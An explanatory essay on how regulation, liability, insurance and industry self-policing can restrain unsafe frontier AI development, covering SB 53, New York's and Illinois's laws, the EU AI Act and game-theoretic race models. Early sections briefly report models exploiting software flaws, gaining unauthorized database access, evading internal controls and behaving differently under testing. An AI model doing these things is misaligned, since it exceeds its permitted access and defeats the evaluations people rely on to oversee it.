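# How regulation can restrain or fail to restrain unsafe AI development

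## What unsafe AI development is and which rules now apply to it

AI regulation is the set of rules governments use to try to influence how companies build, test, use and sell artificial intelligence. Many of these rules cover particular uses, such as automated decisions about loans or jobs. Newer rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability are called frontier developers. The laws identify them by the computing power used to train their models and, for the heavier duties, by revenue as well.

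Such models have large benefits and some severe risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks into malicious use, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control over a model; and wider effects on work and human autonomy. Some of this has already happened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's AI law, cites models that found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

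Governments have set safety rules for comparable dangers in drugs, aviation, nuclear power and banking. Some of those rules changed what companies did, while others had little effect. Whether AI rules change what companies do depends at least as much on economics and politics as on the wording of a statute.

### What makes development unsafe

Unsafe AI development means training, testing, internally using or releasing AI with less care than the risk to others warrants. California's legislature used a similar idea in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which it passed in September 2025. It found that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

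Under this definition, whether development is unsafe depends on the developer's conduct, regardless of whether harm results. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out from pre-release tests that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. Given those test results, releasing them without the safeguards would have been unsafe development, even if nobody ever misused the models.

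A developer can also be careless well before it releases a model. Somebody who steals a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model used inside the company may get around the controls that staff have put on it. SB 53 counts risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and it requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

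It is harder to settle how much care a given risk warrants. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are. Testing does not fully resolve the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected. A developer can therefore take too little care without knowing it, and an outsider who accuses it of doing so may be unable to prove it.

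### Why a developer's own interest may not be enough

Developers already have reasons to be careful, because accidents drive away customers and bring lawsuits. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that set out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Most such risk management was voluntary. Anyone arguing for government rules has to explain why this self-regulation would not be enough.

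Part of the explanation is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Suppose extra testing would cost a developer $20 million and lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. The testing would be worth $100 million to society (a thousandth of $100 billion), five times its cost. But if the developer would bear only $5 billion of the harm, through lost business and court judgments, the testing would be worth only $5 million to the developer, and a company that considers only its own finances would skip it.

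A precaution is worthwhile for the developer when it costs less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the developer's own loss, and worthwhile for the public when it costs less than the same reduction multiplied by everybody's loss. A rule might usefully compel precautions whose cost falls between those two amounts. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made a similar point when he signed his state's AI law in July 2026. The alternative to guardrails, he said, was to let a handful of actors "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people," the Daily Herald reported. But needless delay can also harm people other than the developer. If a model would speed up medical research, patients lose from the delay, and the developer does not bear all of that loss.

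Developers also know more about their models than anyone else does, including which tests they ran, what the results were and how often something went wrong. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the industry, including gaps in what outsiders can learn about safety practices and testing before release. Customers who cannot tell which developers are careful cannot reward them for it. Regulators have the same difficulty and have had to get basic facts from the companies they supervise. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules, was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to press coverage that Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

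Developers are also in a race, in which the rewards for being first tempt each of them to cut safety for speed. A developer might prefer three more months of testing but release now because a rival that does not wait could take its customers. If all of them would accept the delay provided the others did too, a rule that binds everyone can let them test longer without losing customers to each other, which a promise by one company cannot do. In Financial Times reporting that Uuk cites, EU officials warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models out without sufficient safety testing. This is the judgment of people who want more regulation, and it does not measure how much testing competition has displaced.

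### The tools a government has

Disclosure is usually the lightest form of regulation. The government requires a developer to publish or report what it does, but largely lets it decide how to act. A standard is a requirement for judging conduct or a product, such as a minimum level of security for model weights. Licensing, also called approval regulation, forbids an activity until an authority permits it, as with new drugs.

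None of these does much unless someone checks that companies comply. Officials can do this themselves through inspections. An outside party can also carry out an audit, which checks whether a company's conduct or claims meet a standard, and the company often pays for it. Penalties, such as fines or orders to take a product off the market, give companies a reason to comply. Enforcement is what an authority does to detect, correct and punish breaches. Liability lets courts make a company compensate the people it has harmed, and it can also change the company's conduct in advance if the company expects to have to pay.

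Actual laws mix these tools, and the labels can mislead. New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to operate in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact persons, and the statutes do not make the filing depend on any official finding that a model is safe.

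### The rules in December 2026

In the West, the main binding rules on frontier developers come from three American states and the European Union. Congress has passed no equivalent, and the federal government relies largely on voluntary commitments.

| Law | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents to the state | January 1, 2026 |
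| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for incident reports and a disclosure statement on file | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | For the most advanced models: notify the Commission, then assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |

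SB 53 is the model for the other two state laws. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects its weights and how it uses outside evaluators. It must follow the framework and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. All three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, and under SB 53 they must do so to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

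New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and bills developers for its costs. California's statute sets out more of its rules in the law itself, so New York's version may change more after it takes effect.

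The Illinois law requires audits, which neither of the other states does (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement starts in 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). Summaries that give only these dates can mislead, because the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The 2027 provisions mainly cover the disclosure statement, incident reporting, reports on new models and protection for whistleblowers. DLA Piper expects the state laws to have national effects because readers everywhere can see the documents that developers publish for one state.

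The EU's law requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on how to do so, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's AI Office can request information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office still prefers informal talks with providers.

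### When a regime counts as a success

A regulatory regime succeeds if developers act more safely than they would have without it and the added safety justifies the burden of the rules. Passing a law or publishing a document that the law requires does not by itself count as success.

SB 53's effect is hard to judge because we have to compare what developers do with what they would have done without it. California's legislature recorded that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. So when a company that had a framework in 2025 publishes one in 2026, that is almost no evidence that the law changed anything. Better evidence would be a developer that had no framework and started testing its models because it now needed one, or a company that wanted to drop an expensive safeguard but kept it because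 the law had made the company's own promise binding. Stronger security around model weights or a release delayed after bad test results would also count, if the law was the reason.

SB 53 could pass or fail this test, because it requires a developer to describe its approach to dangerous capabilities but does not define how dangerous is too dangerous. A company could comply by setting a lax threshold and keeping to it. The law is also weak on detecting violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions.

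John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that lawmakers should begin with mandatory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, since acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. These arguments are reasonable, and they suggest that the law could be worth having even if it changed little in its first year. But the benefit depends on somebody later using the evidence to change what developers do, which a disclosure law does not guarantee.

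The test should also count a rule's drawbacks, including staff time, fees, and useful products that are delayed or never released. A rule that prevented a few small accidents but delayed a major medical advance by years could fail, while a burdensome rule could pass if it made a catastrophe much less likely. Nobody can currently weigh these effects precisely for AI because experts disagree so widely about the risks, but it is still possible to ask what a rule changed and roughly how large its drawbacks were.

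There is still little public data on the state laws. California's first yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due starting January 1, 2027. New York's is due starting in 2028, and Illinois has until January 1, 2029. Even those figures will need careful interpretation, because a rise in reports could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies have become better at reporting.

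## Find out why developers take risks that others bear

A rule is more likely to change what a developer does if it addresses the developer's reason for doing it. Suppose a company releases a model after less testing than its own safety staff wanted. The company might be ignoring other people's losses, racing a rival or unaware of the danger, or the risk might be so small that nobody would gain from a delay. Making the company pay for harm could help if it is ignoring other people's losses, but would do less if it is racing or doesn't know about the danger. If the risk is that small, it may be best to have no rule.

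Officials can start to tell these cases apart by asking whether the company would delay release if its rivals did too. If it would, the race is probably the problem. If it would release early even without rivals, officials should look at who would bear the harm and what the company knew. Companies have a reason to blame their rivals, so documents written before the decision are better evidence than explanations given afterward. Useful documents would include release plans that changed when a competitor announced a launch and internal estimates of how much time each safeguard takes.

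### A model of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple model of how a race can make developers careless. Two developers compete for a prize that takes many rounds to reach, and in each round a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions take money and time, so a developer that follows them advances one step per round, while one that ignores them advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who finish together split it. A developer that ignores precautions in every round has a probability *p_r* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. If it ignores them half the time, it runs half that risk.

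The model includes three strategies. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, which means that they start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. The developers form a population (100 in the paper's examples) and race in pairs. They tend to copy the strategy of whoever does well rather than calculate the best one. This method, called evolutionary game theory, shows which strategy spreads.

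Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the prize is so large that income along the way hardly matters. Let one unit be half the prize divided by the number of rounds in a safe race. Two safe developers each get 1 unit per round. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they reach it in two-thirds of the time, so each gets 1.5 units per round if it avoids disaster, or 1.5 × (1 − *p_r*) on average. If only one developer is unsafe, it wins the whole prize in that shorter time, for an average of 3 × (1 − *p_r*) units per round, and the safe one gets nothing.

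The pair does better with safety when 1.5 × (1 − *p_r*) is less than 1, or when *p_r* is above 33%. For any speed advantage *s*, the threshold is 1 − 1/*s*.

In a large population, developers tend to adopt the strategy that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Against such a rival, a safe developer averages 0.5 units (1 half the time, nothing otherwise), and an unsafe one averages 2.25 × (1 − *p_r*). Safety does better only when *p_r* is above 78%, or 1 − 1/(3*s*) in general.

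| Chance of disaster | Each developer's payoff, both safe | Each developer's payoff, both unsafe | Safe, against a 50/50 rival | Unsafe, against a 50/50 rival | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Unsafe play, which also pays the pair more |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Unsafe play, although both would gain from safety |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.23 | Safe play |

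Below 33%, developers take risks and are collectively better off for it. Above 78%, they are careful on their own because the danger to themselves is so large. Han and colleagues call the range between the two the dilemma zone, where everyone would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. The model supports a rule to make developers more careful only in this zone.

The payoffs also show that developers' incentives change across the range of the dilemma. At 60%, a developer earns more by being unsafe even if it is sure that its rival will be safe (1.2 units against 1), so assurances about the rival would not be enough to change its choice. Above about 67%, an unsafe developer earns less than a safe one against a safe rival, so a developer that trusted its rival would be safe too. Developers there stay unsafe because they fear being the only safe one and earning nothing.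 Credible information about rivals might be enough to change that, but lower in the range developers also need a reason to be safe when they expect their rivals to be.

Retaliation does not solve the problem in a short race. A developer that stays safe only while its rival does is already half a step behind when it sees the rival cutting corners, and it never catches up.

Even a small speed advantage can create a dilemma. If unsafe developers are only 10% faster, the zone runs from 9% to 70%, because a narrow lead still wins the entire prize. Tools that speed up safety testing would therefore help less than one might expect unless they removed nearly all of the delay. In a very long race, where regular income matters more than the distant prize, the conflict can reverse, and developers may settle on safety when faster, riskier work would have earned them more. The advice depends heavily on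 how close developers think the prize is.

### Punishments, rewards and promises

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added punishment to the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. A safe developer can slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, but doing so also slows the safe developer. In practice, that might mean reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it. In the dilemma zone, punishment generally reduces unsafe play, especially when it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. Even a punishment that slows both equally can work if it is harsh enough.

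The same punishment can do harm when the risk of disaster is low. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers get 1.2 units each and two safe ones get 1 each, so punishment that makes both developers choose safety cuts their payoff by a sixth. When the risk is very high, developers already choose safety, so punishment doesn't change the outcome and anything spent on running the scheme is wasted.

Rewards avoid the damage that punishment does when the risk is low. In the model, a safe developer can speed up another safe developer, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, but again slows itself down by doing so. Developers that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it, so givers remain rare, although they can still help to move the population from unsafe to safe play. Rewards are usually weaker than punishment in the dilemma zone. They do better only when they slow the giver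 a lot and speed up the recipient much more. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that punishment suits technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products. A government that paid for the rewards would not slow itself down in a race, so public funding for safety work might do better than the model suggests.

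A third option is to punish only broken promises. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which developers can agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both sides accept it. If a developer accepts and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution punishes it. A developer that openly declines is not punished, but developers that wanted an agreement will then be unsafe too.

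This works because developers have a reason to sign only when they gain more from being safe. At 60% risk, if they decline, both race unsafely and get 0.6 units each, whereas if they sign and comply, each gets 1. At 20%, declining gives them 1.2 each, so they decline and take the risks that benefit them both. The regulator does not need to know which case applies, but it does need to catch cheats. When punishment is weak, some developers sign, let their partners slow down and then ignore the agreement.

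California's SB 53 partly resembles this arrangement because it holds a large developer to its own published safety framework. But a developer above the law's thresholds must have a framework, whereas signing is optional in the model. The developer also largely writes its own promise, while everyone who signs in the model promises the same thing, which is to be safe in every round.

### What the model leaves out

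The most serious omission is harm to people outside the race. The payoffs and the measure of welfare above count only developers, not the public. Han and colleagues did test a version in which one developer's disaster also damages its rival, but the thresholds for a short race did not change, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has little left to lose.

The previous section imagined a $100 billion accident of which the developer would bear $5 billion, so other people would lose 19 times as much as the developer. Counting those losses too lowers the risk above which safety is better for society from 33% to about 1.7% (33% divided by 20). The developers' own incentives don't change, so they still choose safety unaided only above 78%, and the dilemma now covers risks from about 1.7% to 78%. Benefits to the public from faster progress would raise the lower threshold again,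 and a regulator would have to estimate those as well.

This matters because the original thresholds are so high. Few people would call a technology low-risk if it had a 30% chance of ruining its maker, yet under the model, regulators should leave such a developer alone. That is reasonable only if the developer bears nearly all of the harm. Voluntary commitments have the same weakness. At a 10% chance of disaster, both developers would decline to sign because they gain more from speed, even if the public stood to lose enormously. Commitments can solve the part of the problem caused by the race, but they do not make developers care about losses that fall on others.

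Nobody knows *p_r* for frontier AI, and developers may not learn it in the way the model assumes. They copy success, which is a good guide when disasters are common. But if the chance of disaster were 2%, the odds of seeing 34 unsafe projects in a row without one would be about even, and unsafe development would then look like the better choice. A regulator can still compare the two mistakes it might make. On the figures in the table, each developer loses 0.2 units if the regulator requires safety when the risk is 20%, and 0.4 if it fails to require safety when the risk is 60%. Any harm to outsiders makes the second mistake worse.

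With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one will be unsafe and win. The lower threshold does not change. But a population of 100 that learns by imitation is an odd way to represent a handful of frontier developers, which can watch one another closely and plan ahead. The model also assumes that a careful developer gets nothing if the winner suffers a disaster. If the careful developer got the prize instead, the upper threshold for two developers would fall from 78% to about 54%. Caution would therefore be more attractive if disasters discredited the leader and left a careful rival in business.

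Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead model firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and a catastrophe hurts all of them, whoever causes it. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads to more spending on speed and a higher chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

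When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the first model, a developer becomes careful if the danger to itself is large enough. Here, a firm that drops out is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes, so it may as well try to win. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a summary of the work, suggests this could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology.

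The two models also differ on what happens when one developer slows down alone. In the simple race, that developer loses the prize and does not change the behavior of a rival that is always unsafe. In the AGI model, competitors also slow down if one firm credibly commits to being slower and safer. This matters for policy because only the second result gives much hope that one cautious company could improve the whole industry. Officials could look for this effect by checking whether rivals relaxed their schedules when a company announced a delay.

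In the AGI model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes catastrophe more likely depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has more to devote to it. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe in an industry with many firms but increase it in one with few. Neither model shows which kind of industry frontier AI is. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) call for models that include users and regulators as well as firms. Such models would be a better basis for advice on particular laws.

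### An experiment with volunteers

Models of AI races make assumptions about how people respond to a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond in an online experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, both chose "safe" or "unsafe" without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

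The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it. A setback could then wipe out a winner's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had preregistered their main hypotheses, filing them publicly before collecting the data. One was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but unsafe choices averaged 56% in both groups. The researchers also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but they detected no such link.

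Many participants took the risk even at 90%, which is striking because two people who were safe throughout could expect about 59 points each, whereas two who were unsafe throughout could expect about 7.

Unsafe play was higher, at 64%, in the group with a maximum risk of 10%. But the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and it differed from the others in more than risk. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference in unsafe play was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions, which adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. The result is therefore weak evidence that lower risk made people less careful.

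In exploratory analysis, where researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing, participants were more likely to act unsafely if their opponent had just done so. In one regression, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but the opponent may also have been reacting to what the participant did earlier, so the figure does not isolate the opponent's influence.

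The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often when both sides had just played safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern weakened or reversed. The game's rules may also have produced some of the effect, because only winners could suffer a setback. A player who expected to lose could therefore take the higher immediate payoff from unsafe play at little risk.

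Real people also behaved much less uniformly than the simulated developers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the maximum risk rises, the evolutionary model's main setting predicts unsafe play rates of 99%, 98% and 2%, while volunteers averaged 64%, 56% and 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer match by making the simulated developers behave far more randomly. Even a regulator that could measure the risk should therefore not expect developers to switch suddenly from unsafe to safe conduct at a calculated threshold.

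Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the game, and the results depended mostly on which model played. Average unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for one model to 83% for another, so simulated companies are not yet a good substitute for evidence about real ones.

The experiment shows that people with no shareholders or corporate culture will take risks in response to a rival's risks, and that a greater danger to themselves may not stop them. That is a reason to doubt that threatening each company separately with a penalty will be enough, although the size and certainty of the penalty matter too. The experiment cannot show how often this happens at AI companies. They have lawyers, reputations, months to decide and billions of dollars at stake instead of a few pounds, and they may be able to talk to their rivals. Nobody outside the game could get hurt, so the experiment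 does not test whether people are more careful with other people's safety than with their own earnings.

Company records would be a better test because they could show whether testing time fell after a rival's launch, and whether it fell most at companies that were behind. The European Commission's AI Office could include these questions in its information requests.

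## Decide what can be left to courts, insurers and the industry

Once officials know why developers take risks, they still have to decide whether a state regulator is the right remedy. Courts could make a developer pay for the harm it causes, insurers could demand precautions before covering it, or the industry could police itself. If any of these worked well enough, a government could avoid building an agency that would need scarce AI expertise and might delay useful work.

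### When lawsuits are enough

Much of the economic thinking on this choice goes back to Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which compared the two as ways to prevent accidents. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, whether anybody would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will weigh each precaution against the harm it prevents, even if officials know little about either. A regulator that can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

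But the company has to expect to pay. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumes that a company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize *x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*). Here *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)* × *h*. The company chooses that level only if victims always sue and it can pay in full. Otherwise it spends too little on care. Lawyers call a company that can't pay in full judgment-proof.

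Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets can choose among three levels of testing for a model that could cause a $100 billion accident.

| Testing | Price of testing | Chance of accident | Price plus expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected cost if victims always sue | Developer's expected cost if they sue half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0 | 1% | $1,000 million | $200 million | $100 million |
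| Extended | $50 million | 0.6% | $650 million | $170 million | $110 million |
| Intensive | $200 million | 0.3% | $500 million | $260 million | $230 million |

Intensive testing is best for society. But the developer can lose no more than the $20 billion it has, so it prefers extended testing, or basic testing if victims sue only half the time. It may make these choices even if it knows exactly how dangerous its model is.

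Courts can correct part of the problem by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that if victims sue only half the time, doubling the damages would restore the incentive to take care. But larger damages don't affect a developer whose liability would already exceed its assets.

A negligence rule can do better than making a developer pay for every accident. Under this rule, the developer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. With $30 billion in assets and victims who always sue, the developer in the example would choose extended testing, at an expected cost of $230 million, if it had to pay for every accident. If intensive testing protected it from paying any damages, it would choose that instead, for $200 million.

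The court would then have to work out how much testing was adequate. Shavell notes that a negligence rule does little to control conduct that courts find hard to assess, such as research and development. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that courts in practice tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every frontier developer tests too little, a court may not find any of them negligent.

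Regulation and liability can also work together. Shavell imagines companies that could each cause $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. If each has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than regulation alone, and a combination does best. With the combination, the regulator can require $70 of care instead of the $86 it would require if nobody could sue, because most companies will do more than the minimum to avoid paying damages. If assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time, regulation alone does as well as the combination, and the regulator has to require $86 of care again.

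### How AI compares

Frontier developers know their own models better than regulators do, which favors liability, but they may still misjudge the danger. Trout argues that the founders of technology companies tend to be overconfident, and that the company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. A government may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as which foreign agencies are trying to steal model weights. In Shavell's model, the case for regulation over liability is stronger when the danger is much larger than companies think.

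Developers differ in their ability to pay damages. Trout asked whether they could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many of the startups probably could not. OpenAI was harder to judge. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but it had lost an estimated $5 billion the year before, and a company that has just caused a disaster may not be able to raise money at its old valuation. These figures are more than a year old, and the startups' finances have changed since. The size of the accident matters more than the developer's finances, because a $20 billion loss would be small compared with the worst outcomes that experts discuss, and no court could award damages after human extinction.

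Whether victims would sue depends on the kind of harm. If a developer's agent deleted a bank's records, the bank would know whom to blame and could afford lawyers. If criminals used a model to help plan an attack, victims might never learn which model it was, and the developer would argue that the criminals caused the harm. People would find it even harder to sue over a slow loss of jobs or of trust in the news, because the harm is spread across many people and has many causes.

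The strongest argument for liability is that it costs less to run than regulation, since courts act only after something goes wrong, while a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Frontier AI also has few developers, so supervising them would be cheap relative to the harm they could do, though supervising the many thousands of businesses that use their models would not be.

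This suggests leaving many ordinary product failures to courts and customers. A chatbot that invents company policies annoys the businesses that pay for it, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the problem. The case for regulation is much stronger for rare disasters that harm people who never bought the product. Even then, it makes sense to keep liability as well, because a developer that can't pay the damages from a catastrophe may still be able to pay those from a serious accident.

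### When insurers restrain their clients

A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, a problem called moral hazard. But the insurer has a reason to prevent those losses. It can inspect its clients, and charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. Whether insurance makes an industry safer depends on which effect is larger.

Trout notes that American car insurers paid for research into crash safety and lobbied for mandatory airbags, and that drivers who let their insurers monitor them became about 30% safer. But Trout also notes that some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients bury damaging information. Insurers save money when fewer people get hurt, but also when victims can't prove who is responsible. Trout therefore favors liability rules that are clear and strict, because they leave less to gain from legal maneuvers.

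Insurers try hardest to prevent losses when they specialize in one industry and have a few clients with very large policies. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. For an insurer with many small policies, it is cheaper to wait for claims and then adjust prices. An insurer can't wait if one disaster could bankrupt it, but it usually responds by excluding that disaster from its policies. Trout expects that almost all existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers therefore have little reason to restrain AI developers from the most dangerous work.

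Trout would require the few frontier developers to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of coverage for named catastrophes. They could not buy it from a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the subsidiary would do whatever the parent wanted. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of coverage, at a premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. The market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers pool the risk.

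If a $100 billion accident had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, but even an insurer providing $2 billion of cover would expect to pay out only $20 million. A premium based on the insured loss would reflect only 2% of the expected harm. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, such as refusing to cover a developer that protects its weights badly. Trout also doubts that money alone would be enough, and suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

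Insurers would also have to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened. According to Trout, they have done fairly well with risks they recognized but could not measure precisely, including nuclear accidents, but badly with risks they had not imagined, such as the September 11 attacks and the business losses from long pandemic lockdowns.

### Sharing the bill for a nuclear accident

The closest precedent for insuring catastrophes by law is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It capped the liability of American nuclear plants to encourage private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, which can add about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service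 (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, including a 5% surcharge, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, if damages exceeded that total, Congress would have to decide whether more relief was needed.

Sharing the cost of a nuclear accident among reactor owners provides victims with far more money than a single utility might be able to pay, but it does little to penalize the utility at fault. In a $10 billion accident, the insurer would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay $100 million, or 1% of the harm, the same as the owner of a reactor on the other side of the country. The owner at fault would also lose an expensive reactor, which is probably a stronger incentive to prevent accidents.

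Much of the pressure for safety therefore has to come from inspection. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the private coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets premiums partly on what it finds. It was already insuring operators in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Congress had added the shared payments in 1975, but operators did not set up an effective body to monitor one another until after the accident.

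A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. With six developers, each would pay about 17% of the shared costs, so they would have more reason to watch one another than reactor owners do. But each developer's share of a $15 billion bill would be $2.5 billion, which a startup might not be able to pay.

### Two industries that policed themselves

Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after realizing that they were "hostages of each other" because one company's accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. INPO inspects plants, grades them and recommends improvements. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but its members also have money at stake, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums.

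INPO is also backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's license. INPO has used that power indirectly. In one case that Trout describes, INPO gave the commission damaging information about a plant's owner, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

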